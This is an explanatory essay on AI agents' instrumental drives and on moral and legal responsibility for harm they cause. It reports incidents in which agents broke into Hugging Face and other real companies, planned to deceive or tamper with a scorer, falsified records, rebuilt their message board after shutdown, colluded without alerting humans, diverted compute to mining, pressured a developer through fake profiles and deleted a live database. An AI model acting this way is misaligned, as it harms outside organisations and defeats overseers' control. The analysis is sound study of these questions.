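Until recently there was little evidence of agents gathering resources that nobody had offered them. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes one of the first documented cases, which happened while the team was training an agent called ROME to carry out software tasks. The firewall of Alibaba's cloud service flagged suspicious traffic, some of which looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. But the alerts kept returning, and when the team compared their times with the training records, it found that the traffic occurred while the agent was running code.

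ROME had diverted processors intended for its own training to mining, which its task instructions had not mentioned. The team considered this a side effect of training an agent to use tools freely in pursuit of rewards. However, the paper describes the episode only briefly, and it isn't obvious how mining would have helped with a software task. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which had a use for money, ROME may have learned a useless behavior during training, but it would still have used Alibaba's computing power.

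A Claude model provides a clearer example of seeking money for a purpose. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 decided it needed an account on a public website for sharing software. The account required an email address, and the email address required a phone number. Claude could not find a free phone number, so it tried several ways of getting funds to pay for one, all of which failed. It then found an email provider that did not require a number and stopped trying to get money.

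This fits the idea of an instrumental goal almost exactly, since Claude sought money only while money would help and stopped when it found a cheaper route. Such a goal can also be modest. Trying to get enough money for a phone number falls well short of accumulating power for its own sake.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack is the largest known case of AI agents acting together against an organisation without authorisation. Two accounts of it appeared in August, OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is by two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It drew on about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and a copy of the messages the agents exchanged.

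OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent is given a piece of software and a particular flaw in it, which it must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. It turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could see what the models could do.

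About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was publicly available.

Some of ExploitGym's 898 tasks were impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and the benchmark's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of all the tasks could not be solved using the intended flaw. Nobody included impossible tasks on purpose, but it is often hard to know whether a flaw can be exploited until someone does it. An agent that never gives up will keep looking for another way to solve such a task. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

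There had been warnings for two months.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | During training, agents that lacked files they needed left notes for each other in a shared software store and found ways onto the internet. | An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access. |
| 26 June–4 July | Agents in an earlier ExploitGym run took administrator control of the store and eventually overloaded it. | On 27 June on-call staff traced an alert to the run and advised that it need not stop. |
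| 5–7 July | The first group of agents lost access to the store. | OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the weakness it had found and resumed the tests. |
| 8–9 July | New agents set up another message board and reached the internet again. | OpenAI did not detect this. |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. |
| 16–17 July | Other agents were still running at OpenAI. | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker. OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer. |
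| 19–21 July | Agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, stop the tests, connect them with the break-in and disclose it. |

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have triggered a faster response. It also says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the significance of the first message board when they approved the restart.

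An agent started the main message board after working for seven hours and finding that its task was impossible, because the program discarded whatever the flaw produced. It had noticed other agents using the same software store, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined, and many expressed excitement at finding one another. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

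About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same impossible task and a much larger computing budget. The first agent gave it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The second agent divided the work among hundreds of others and, while it was active, sent around a tenth of all assignments on the board.

The agents were trying to pass the test, and within hours they discovered how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their work to confirm that they had used the intended flaw. Agents that had already seen their flag by other means called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. Most of the large projects on the board were attempts to deceive or tamper with this scorer.

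OpenAI was not using such a scorer. An agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag it had calculated, so the break-in that followed was meant to solve a problem that did not exist.

The agents were looking for records of earlier tests in datasets on Hugging Face, which might reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July one agent found working login details that people had accidentally exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. The next day agents found a way into the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined in, and about 700 took part overall.

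The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production systems, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of Hugging Face's infrastructure to having administrator-level access to several parts. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the leading coordinators, suddenly stopped running. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process ended them, but do not know what it was.

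Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another withdrew after concluding that the activity was malicious, and a third kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines. When one agent asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

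The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, while others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one.

### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and agreed the seven questions they would answer. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not run the internal research model to see how it behaved.

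They had far more material than three people could read. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and might even have lied to them.

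The investigators estimated that their records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the period. Agents had falsified entries in roughly 7% of the records, apparently as small experiments, and more careful falsification would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's model for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues say they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

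The main facts are still fairly secure, because the messages survive and OpenAI's account agrees on the broad sequence of events. Claims about how common a motive was, or that no agent ever did a particular thing, are less secure. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the company's explanation of how training produced the behaviour.

### Do the drives explain the attack?

Some of these agents were willing to end their own runs, although the simplest reading of the self-preservation drive predicts that they would try to keep running. Studying the scorer often required an experiment that would probably ruin an agent's own task or end its run, and other agents recruited volunteers. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". An agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early, then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice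 rational."

This evidence fits Omohundro's actual argument better than it fits the simple reading. He argues that an agent that can no longer achieve its goal has no reason to keep running. Poisoned agents believed they were in that position. An agent that still expected to pass made the opposite choice. It had prepared a risky experiment on the scorer, but abandoned the plan minutes before submitting because it estimated less than a 5% chance that the experiment would help and perhaps more than a 20% chance that it would spoil its result. This is the same kind of calculation as in the shutdown example.

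But the argument does not explain why agents helped others when they had nothing to gain. An agent whose only goal was to pass its own test would have been indifferent to the others' tests, yet agents shared discoveries freely and seldom took advantage of others' work without contributing. Some also came under pressure from other agents. One stopped trying to postpone its experiment after another told it that the result would "save hundreds" and urged it to honour its commitment.

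Training most likely explains the agents' loyalty to the group. OpenAI teaches its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes that they extended the habit to unofficial channels. It found that agents had occasionally collaborated through such channels during training and that rewards had reinforced the behaviour. If so, the agents were loyal because loyalty had been rewarded in training, rather than because each had calculated that it would help.

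The group preserved its work. The first agent's notes remained after its budget ran out, and later agents could still use access that earlier ones had obtained. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the attackers had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. Scientific American also describes how agents re-created their message board by another method after OpenAI had rebuilt the system and deleted the first one. Stopping a particular agent did little to stop the activity, which matters for safety plans that rely on switching an agent off.

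The evidence for a drive to acquire resources is stronger. Agents collected passwords, internet access, storage on a stranger's account and control of another company's rented computer. An AI system classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

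The 66 are especially interesting because many agents had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. They expected access to be useful somehow, much as Bostrom's thesis would predict. But they weren't seeking power indiscriminately. When the coordinator with the large budget learned that Hugging Face had no connection with its test, it seems to have lost interest in the attack.

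The case clearly shows creativity. The agents had been given no way to communicate, so they invented one, along with personal mailboxes, rules for claiming and vetoing jobs, and digital signatures after one agent accidentally impersonated another. The evidence for efficiency is more mixed. The coordinator divided the work to avoid duplicated effort, but the whole process was a very inefficient way to submit an answer the agents already had.

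That mistake also shows a limit to the agents' self-awareness. They tracked their remaining budgets, knew that they would stop running once they submitted an answer, and understood that their memory was separate from the stored record of their actions. They used all of this in planning, but they never discovered how OpenAI would mark their work, which was the most important fact about their situation.

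### Who was improving the models?

None of this required an AI to redesign itself. The agents built better tools and shared them, which is self-improvement in a limited sense. But the change in their character came from OpenAI's training. OpenAI's engineers had chosen to make the research model persistent and set the tasks and the rules for rewarding success.

Those rules sometimes rewarded the wrong thing. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the setup, copied the original and received full reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer and changed the time, and was also rewarded. OpenAI later found that cheating and probing for weaknesses had increased over training runs that contributed to the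 research model.

This complicates the claim that nobody programmed the drives. Nobody wrote an instruction to break into other computers, and OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty tasks when it finds them, but its training still strengthened the tendency.

The same report suggests that design can do much to counteract the tendency. OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that using the instructions and software from its public products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. These are the company's own preliminary results, and they concern a risk it now has good reason to look for. They also mean that the tendency depended heavily on how people chose to run the model.

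People still made the largest decisions at OpenAI. They chose what to train, turned off the safeguards, let the June run continue and restarted the tests in July. On 25 July they stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

AI is changing how much people can know when they decide whether to approve a new model. OpenAI used AI to search millions of past training and test runs for signs of misconduct, and is expanding its use of AI to monitor its models' reasoning. It has also had its models search the company's systems for security weaknesses. If an AI misses something in that work, the person who approves the next model may never hear about it.

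### The other companies' disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third at the time of its report.

In each case, Claude was doing an exercise in breaking into a fictional target. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests. Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That seems largely fair, since Claude had been instructed to attack something and had been given wrong information about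 what was real.

The three models involved reacted differently as the evidence mounted:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one and reached several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5, the model that had looked for phone money, published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had realised early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar said 2026.
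- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. When it realised that the target had nothing to do with the exercise, it stopped.

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic rightly cautions against drawing conclusions from three cases that differed in many other ways. The cases do show that recognising a situation as real is not enough to make a model stop, since Opus 4.7 recognised this and continued. The Mythos 5 case also shows a drawback of training and testing models in realistic simulations, because a model that has seen many of them has some reason to doubt that a real situation is real.

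In a similar incident, a Meta model told to hack a fictitious company instead broke into a real one whose website used the same name, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Irregular had again left internet access open by mistake, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

Google disclosed its incidents last, in September, although they dated from May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems during another exercise run by Irregular, again after a fictional company turned out to share a real one's name. Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real.

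The British government's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model it was testing submitted malicious code to a public software project. The model then created online profiles and used them to press the developer in charge to approve the code, but he refused.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had wrongly lumped these cases together. OpenAI's agents found their own way out, Anthropic and Meta accidentally left a connection open, and the AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. In his view, their common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

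## Whether undesigned behaviour leaves a gap in moral responsibility

If Martin is right that nobody was monitoring the agents, it is fairly easy to find someone to blame for the break-ins, because somebody should have been monitoring them. Blame is harder to assign when a developer tests a system carefully, watches it closely and still cannot know what it is about to do. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether anyone is to blame for the harm in such cases, mostly with learning machines in mind. Systems that rewrite themselves, or that develop drives nobody gave them, make the question harder in some ways and easier in others.

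### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the way people ordinarily divide up responsibility for machines. A manufacturer specifies how its product will behave, and the operating manual hands control to the user. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn:

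1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what it would do.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so its maker and operator can no longer predict or control some of its actions.
3. It is therefore not fair to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

He adds that society can't realistically give up such machines, because simpler ones could not do the same work. So he expects the gap to widen.

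One of his examples is an elevator system that learns a building's traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it can't predict what the elevators will do on a particular morning. Some mistakes are unavoidable because the system learns by making them.

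In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and gallops into a small child. Nobody told it to gallop, and its goal took no account of the child's safety. Its switch to galloping is very close to what Omohundro, three years later, would call the efficiency drive.

Matthias describes the loss of control as gradual. A programmer who writes every line can explain and correct each one. In a neural network, what the system has learned is spread across many numbers that nobody can read directly. Genetic programming reduces control further because the software evolves by variation and selection, and the designer "creates a machine that programs itself". If the resulting agent works out of the designer's sight, she may learn of a fault too late to step in.

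In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning about the dangers. He calls this a different point, though many of his critics consider it the main one.

### Programmer, commander or machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an autonomous aircraft does it.

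The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the military that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case those who sent it into battle accepted the risk. The more the aircraft learns from its own experience, the less its decisions reflect the programmers' work. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who cannot fairly be blamed for what their children do after leaving home.

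Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with long-range artillery. An officer who orders fire accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this approach works for weapons that are merely unreliable, but that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer would have to answer for a decision he did not make.

That leaves the machine, which Sparrow thinks nobody could punish in any meaningful sense. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to deserve punishment. He believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

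The July attack on Hugging Face has the same three candidates for responsibility as there would be for an act of war: the people who trained the models, the people who ran the test, and the agents. The comparison with parents doesn't fit OpenAI very well, because parents can't run a child through a vast number of practice tasks, reward persistence, and keep a switch that stops the child.

Sparrow also assumes that if an action is truly an agent's own, nobody else can be responsible for it. That seems too strong. A hired killer makes his own decision to shoot, but the gang leader who paid him is still to blame. Someone who carelessly leaves a loaded gun with a man he knows to be violent is also to blame if that man shoots somebody.

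### The gaps that money can fill

People who disagree about the responsibility gap are often talking about different things. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. They think Matthias described only the gap in culpability. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, the legal scholar Danaher describes another gap, in which the public wants to punish someone but no one deserves it.

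| Gap | What is missing | Example | Would compensation fill it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | A self-driving car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented. | No. Paying does not make anyone blameworthy. |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their conduct to the people it affects | A doctor cannot explain the AI diagnosis she relied on. | No. The patient still has no explanation. |
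| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to a forum such as a court or parliament | A contractor cannot or will not say why its software refused someone welfare. | No. A settlement may even end the questioning. |
| Active responsibility | People who regard preventing harm as their job, and are able and willing to do it | A manager thinks only about the technical benefits of a product. | Partly, if the prospect of paying makes people more careful. |
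| Retribution | A deserving target for the wish to punish | A robot kills a factory worker, and the public wants someone in prison. | No. The wish is for punishment. |

Money can fill a separate compensation gap, where a victim has a loss and nobody has a duty to pay for it. Danaher thinks this gap is fairly easy to close through strict or vicarious liability or a social insurance fund. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that compensation is one of the purposes of blaming people, but they worry that lawmakers will address only compensation. A rich company can pay and carry on as before. If a fund had automatically covered Hugging Face's losses, the payment would not have helped Hugging Face understand why the agents came.

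Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that culpability gaps are older than AI, since the problem of many hands arises in any large bureaucracy. Some of the failures at OpenAI were of this older kind. Misjudging the first message board was a failure of active responsibility, and people could have avoided it without predicting anything the agents would do.

Danaher's argument depends partly on psychology experiments in which people tend to punish according to what they think an offender deserves, even when they say they care more about deterrence. He worries that people who can't find a deserving offender will pick a scapegoat or lose faith in the courts. But he doesn't think the wish to punish shows that somebody deserves punishment. If nobody does, a strict believer in retribution has no grounds for complaint, because no guilty person has escaped punishment.

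### The decision to release

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle. Once it sets off, she can neither control it nor predict precisely what it will do. She sends it out without trying to find or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though she had no control over the vehicle at the moment of the accident, because she did have control over sending it out.

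A machine's autonomy is not an excuse in itself. A gap can open only where people took due care and meant no harm. Königs asks for an example of conduct that would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine had caused the damage, but is innocent because the machine was autonomous. Until someone gives one, he sees little reason to believe in the gap.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who believe responsibility gaps exist, agree with much of this. They would blame a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon, or a car executive who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. They are less sure about blaming developers who have little say in such decisions. The same distinction applies within an AI company, where the engineer who wrote a faulty training task may have had nothing to do with turning off the safeguards.

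This doesn't prove that someone is always to blame. If the engineer had taken every reasonable precaution, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, would say that harm from the machine was either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others behind it. They find no responsibility gap in either case. For them, the main question is whether the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable.

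Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a similar comparison with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone involved took proper care. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply, people have a reasonable idea of what proper care means for a bridge. People still disagree about what it means for AI, and leaving the answer to engineers would let the industry decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

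Danaher raises the further difficulty that the blame may be too small for the harm. Suppose a large team builds a sophisticated robot, each member makes a minor contribution, and the robot does something terrible. Everyone may deserve a little blame without anyone deserving as much as the victims' families think appropriate. I don't think blaming the person who approved the release fully solves this, because that person may also have made only a modest mistake.

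### Sharing responsibility, or accepting it in advance

Sparrow considers his three candidates for responsibility one at a time. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command shows how several people can answer for the same act, each according to their part in it. Companies also have hierarchies. At OpenAI, the staff who let the June run continue, the leaders who approved the restart and the people who designed the training each made different decisions, which can be judged separately. A person is not automatically less guilty because others were involved, as when two people rob a bank together.

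Someone could also agree beforehand to answer for whatever a system does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility and suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept it. Kiener (2022) examines whether people can close responsibility gaps at will in this way. A promise can create a duty to explain, apologise and pay. It is less clear that a promise can create guilt, since a mother who offers to go to prison for her son's burglary does not become guilty of it.

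Danaher considers a rule for companies under which senior managers know from the start that they will answer for their robots. They would then have good reason to build in off switches, and could hardly complain of unfairness later. But he also describes the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was executed in 1946 for war crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines. Many people think this was unjust, because communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Danaher adds that the rule might slow down useful technology, and would be hard to apply to a scattered group of programmers with no one in charge.

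The arrangement seems most useful before any harm occurs, because an executive who has agreed to accept responsibility for a test is likely to ask who is monitoring it.

### Is there a gap at all?

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology has not created a gap in responsibility. He therefore disagrees both with pessimists who want to halt AI and with optimists who hope to bridge the gap. Königs lists Johannes Himmelreich among others who deny that such gaps arise.

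Himmelreich's definition helps explain why the idea of a responsibility gap is tempting. As Königs reports it, a gap exists when a very simple agent does something for which nobody is responsible, although a human who did the same thing would be responsible. Ohm invited this comparison when he told the Senate to imagine an OpenAI employee in place of the agent. Königs objects that the comparison is too vague, because one can imagine a human who did the same thing and had a good excuse.

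Königs does not rule out responsibility gaps, but he argues that if they occur they need not worry us much. He rejects the fear that they would encourage harmful conduct, with disastrous consequences. Danaher goes further in a later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, and argues that some gaps are welcome. His argument concerns handing tragic choices to machines, and deciding whether to break into Hugging Face was not a tragic choice.

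Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that an unproblematic responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This is largely a dispute about words, because Königs had already said that if a gap is by definition a problem, then his view is that there are no gaps.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the existing concept defective and proposes replacing it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating knowledge from control is useful for large agent incidents. Investigators who face falsified records, as Wijk and colleagues did, may be unable to find out who was to blame even if someone was.

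Once the definitions are settled, the two sides agree more than they seem to. Hardly anyone would excuse a careless developer, and most would accept that a careful one may be blameless. They still disagree about how much care is enough, and about whether harm by a machine is worse than any other accident when no one is to blame.

### What self-modification adds

Matthias's description of the programmer's shrinking role suggests that each round of self-modification takes a system's behaviour further from anything a person chose. As a claim about the details of its behaviour, this is plausible. Suppose that each time a system modifies itself, there is a 1% chance that it alters something its developer was relying on for safety. The figure is invented, but the arithmetic shows how small risks build up. After 100 independent rounds, the chance of at least one such alteration is

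1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The developer now knows much less about the system than she did on the day of its release, but she has much better reason to expect that something has gone wrong. If she inspects the system every ten rounds and can find and reverse any harmful change, the risk between inspections is just under 10%. People can therefore partly control how far the system departs from what they chose. They lose that control if the system can evade inspection, which is why its drive to preserve itself matters so much.

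The effect on the system's aims is harder to predict. If Omohundro is right that a system will protect its goal, the hundredth version will still pursue the goal its developer gave it, though by methods she has never seen. She could not disown that goal merely because the system had become better at achieving it. If Salib is right that goals tend to shift from one version to the next, the later system may pursue a goal that nobody gave it, which would make Matthias's argument much more persuasive.

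Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a standard of "meaningful human control". The standard requires the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons. It also requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person understood what the system could and could not do and knew that she might have to answer for that action. They say that systems able to reprogram themselves may not meet it. A company that releases a system knowing that no such person exists has created the responsibility gap itself, so it can't reasonably use the gap as an excuse.

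Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, argues that holding developers responsible will eventually become a formality, because they will no longer make the real decisions once AI systems pursue their own goals, adapt and plan strategically. He proposes a limited legal status for AI, though Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, warns that people could use it to avoid responsibility.

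The events of July don't yet support Brensing's view, since people at OpenAI still made the largest decisions, and responsibility for those decisions is more than a formality.

Brensing also reports two cases that Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025. An "escaped" AI acts beyond its owner's control, while an "orphan" AI no longer has an owner. OpenAI's agents escaped, but their owner was known once OpenAI came forward. An orphan is more troubling because accountability can be missing even when someone was culpable. Whoever launched it may have been reckless, but if that person has died, nobody is left to explain it, switch it off or apologise.

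### Whether a predicted drive counts as a warning

The opposite claim is that the drives leave no gap in responsibility, because Omohundro told developers what general kind of behaviour to expect. Matthias would probably not accept this. He writes that knowing 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance does not settle who is responsible for a particular failure, since a statistic does not guarantee against error. But blame does not require that much knowledge, since a drunk driver is to blame for a crash even though he did not know whom he would hit, or that he would hit anyone.

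A warning also affects how much blame someone deserves. Danaher reserves retributive blame for people who intended harm, or who were reckless or grossly negligent. A developer who has never heard of the drives may only be careless, but one who understands the danger and ignores it is reckless, and is therefore a fair target for the anger that Danaher thought no one would deserve.

Still, knowing about a danger is different from being able to control it. A campsite owner can't stop a river from flooding, but he can put the tents somewhere else, and he is to blame if he leaves them by the water. Similarly, a developer who can't remove a drive from a system can limit what the system has access to, or decline to release it.

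Suppose a developer has been warned that her system may try to avoid shutdown, and she takes every precaution that could reasonably be asked of her. She penalises every way of avoiding shutdown she can think of, brings in outside testers, restricts the system's access and monitors it. The system still escapes by a route none of them had considered. It would be harsh to blame her for the escape unless the stakes were so high that she should not have built the system at all. So being able to predict the drive to avoid shutdown makes the gap in responsibility much smaller but does not quite close it.

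Since the disclosures of 2026, doubts about the theory have been a much weaker excuse for a leading AI company. Ignorance may still be a good excuse for a florist who uses an agent to order stock and relies on the developer's assurance that it is safe.

The claims about drives and self-modification are compatible, because one concerns the details of a system's behaviour and the other its general kind. Matthias's argument works only if responsibility depends on being able to foresee the details, but for most judgements of carelessness it is enough that the general kind of behaviour was foreseeable.

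### Could the system itself deserve blame?

Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires suffering. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment if the robot did not mind. He adds that its suffering would have to matter to us morally, so that if we discovered we had punished the wrong robot, we would feel we had seriously wronged it. Sparrow notes that such machines would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war, since we would have to mourn their deaths as we do soldiers' deaths.

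A self-preservation drive does not meet this test, because an agent can have one without suffering. A threat to switch the agent off might change its behaviour, but that would not be evidence of guilt, because spikes on a window ledge also change the behaviour of pigeons.

One can doubt that blame requires suffering, since we blame friends for lying without wanting to punish them. Danaher concentrates on what a wrongdoer must be able to think. It must know that its action could cause harm, and either intend the harm or be reckless or grossly negligent about it. Some philosophers add that it must be conscious of the relevant beliefs and intentions. Danaher doubted that robots could meet these conditions, partly because the chess and face-recognition programs of the time worked without anything much like human beliefs or moral understanding.

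That part of his argument is less convincing now. Unlike a chess program, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face considered the ethics of what they were doing, at least in their written reasoning.

One reason to hesitate before calling the models guilty is that their written reasoning may not have caused their actions. Another is that attacks dropped sharply when the models ran under the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products, which suggests that their conduct depended less on any settled judgement of their own than on how people had set them up. Human conduct also depends on circumstances, but we usually expect an adult who objects to burglary to keep objecting when given different instructions.

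The ability to model itself would help a system meet the conditions for blame, because it can't restrain itself without some idea of what it is about to do. But a system could have an excellent self-model and use it only to avoid detection. To deserve blame, it would also need the other parts of capacity-responsibility, which include treating other people's interests as a reason to stop and acting on that reason fairly reliably. If Sparrow is right, it would also have to be able to suffer. No experiment has yet shown all of these abilities in one system.

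It would also be hard to say which system to blame. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, and many had stopped running before anyone at OpenAI knew what they had done. A self-modifying system might take only minutes to replace the version that did the harm. Blaming the new version would make sense only if it kept enough of the original's character and judgement.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* nevertheless makes a case for punishing the machines themselves. One practical danger is that manufacturers might welcome this as a way to avoid blame. Danaher describes research in which people blamed a delivery robot more when it had greater autonomy, and less when it explained what it was doing. In another study, people held robots more responsible when the robots looked more human. A company that wanted to escape criticism would therefore have some reason to build a humanlike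 robot that didn't explain its actions. The company should still be criticised for any carelessness of its own, even if the robot fully deserved blame.

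## Civil liability when a system exceeds its instructions or changes after release

To get compensation, a victim has to show that some person or company has a legal duty to pay for her loss, but not that anyone, human or machine, is morally to blame. Courts have several ways of finding such a duty, and the same accident can lead to different results under each.

Suppose a company that sells theatre tickets online licenses an AI agent from a developer. It gives the agent a payment card and access to its servers, and tells it to keep the site running. When a popular musical goes on sale, the site slows badly. The agent rents twenty extra machines from a cloud provider, but they are not enough. To save time, it rewrites its own software to remove a check that confirms who owns a machine before the agent changes anything on it. It then finds a password in an old file, uses it to log in to a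 twenty-first machine, and erases the disk to make room.

That machine belongs to a retired teacher. Years ago she hired the same web designer as the ticket company, and he left several clients' passwords in one file. The ticket site stays up all evening, but she loses twenty years of family photographs and the records of the private tutoring she does for extra income.

Something similar has already happened. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem while working at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the company's live database. PocketOS was itself using the agent, so it could at least seek a remedy under its contracts, whereas the teacher has no contract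 with anyone involved.

The ticket company would almost certainly have to pay for the twenty rented machines, because it gave the agent a card for roughly this purpose.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the teacher must prove that a defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and that the loss was of a foreseeable kind.

California's duty rule is broad. People are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person, according to a California Legislature analysis. The teacher can rely on this rule without a contract. Courts are more cautious about such claims when someone has lost only money, as a theatregoer might if the site had crashed, and they have not always agreed that erased files count as damaged property.

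The American judge Learned Hand put the test for breach into algebra in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

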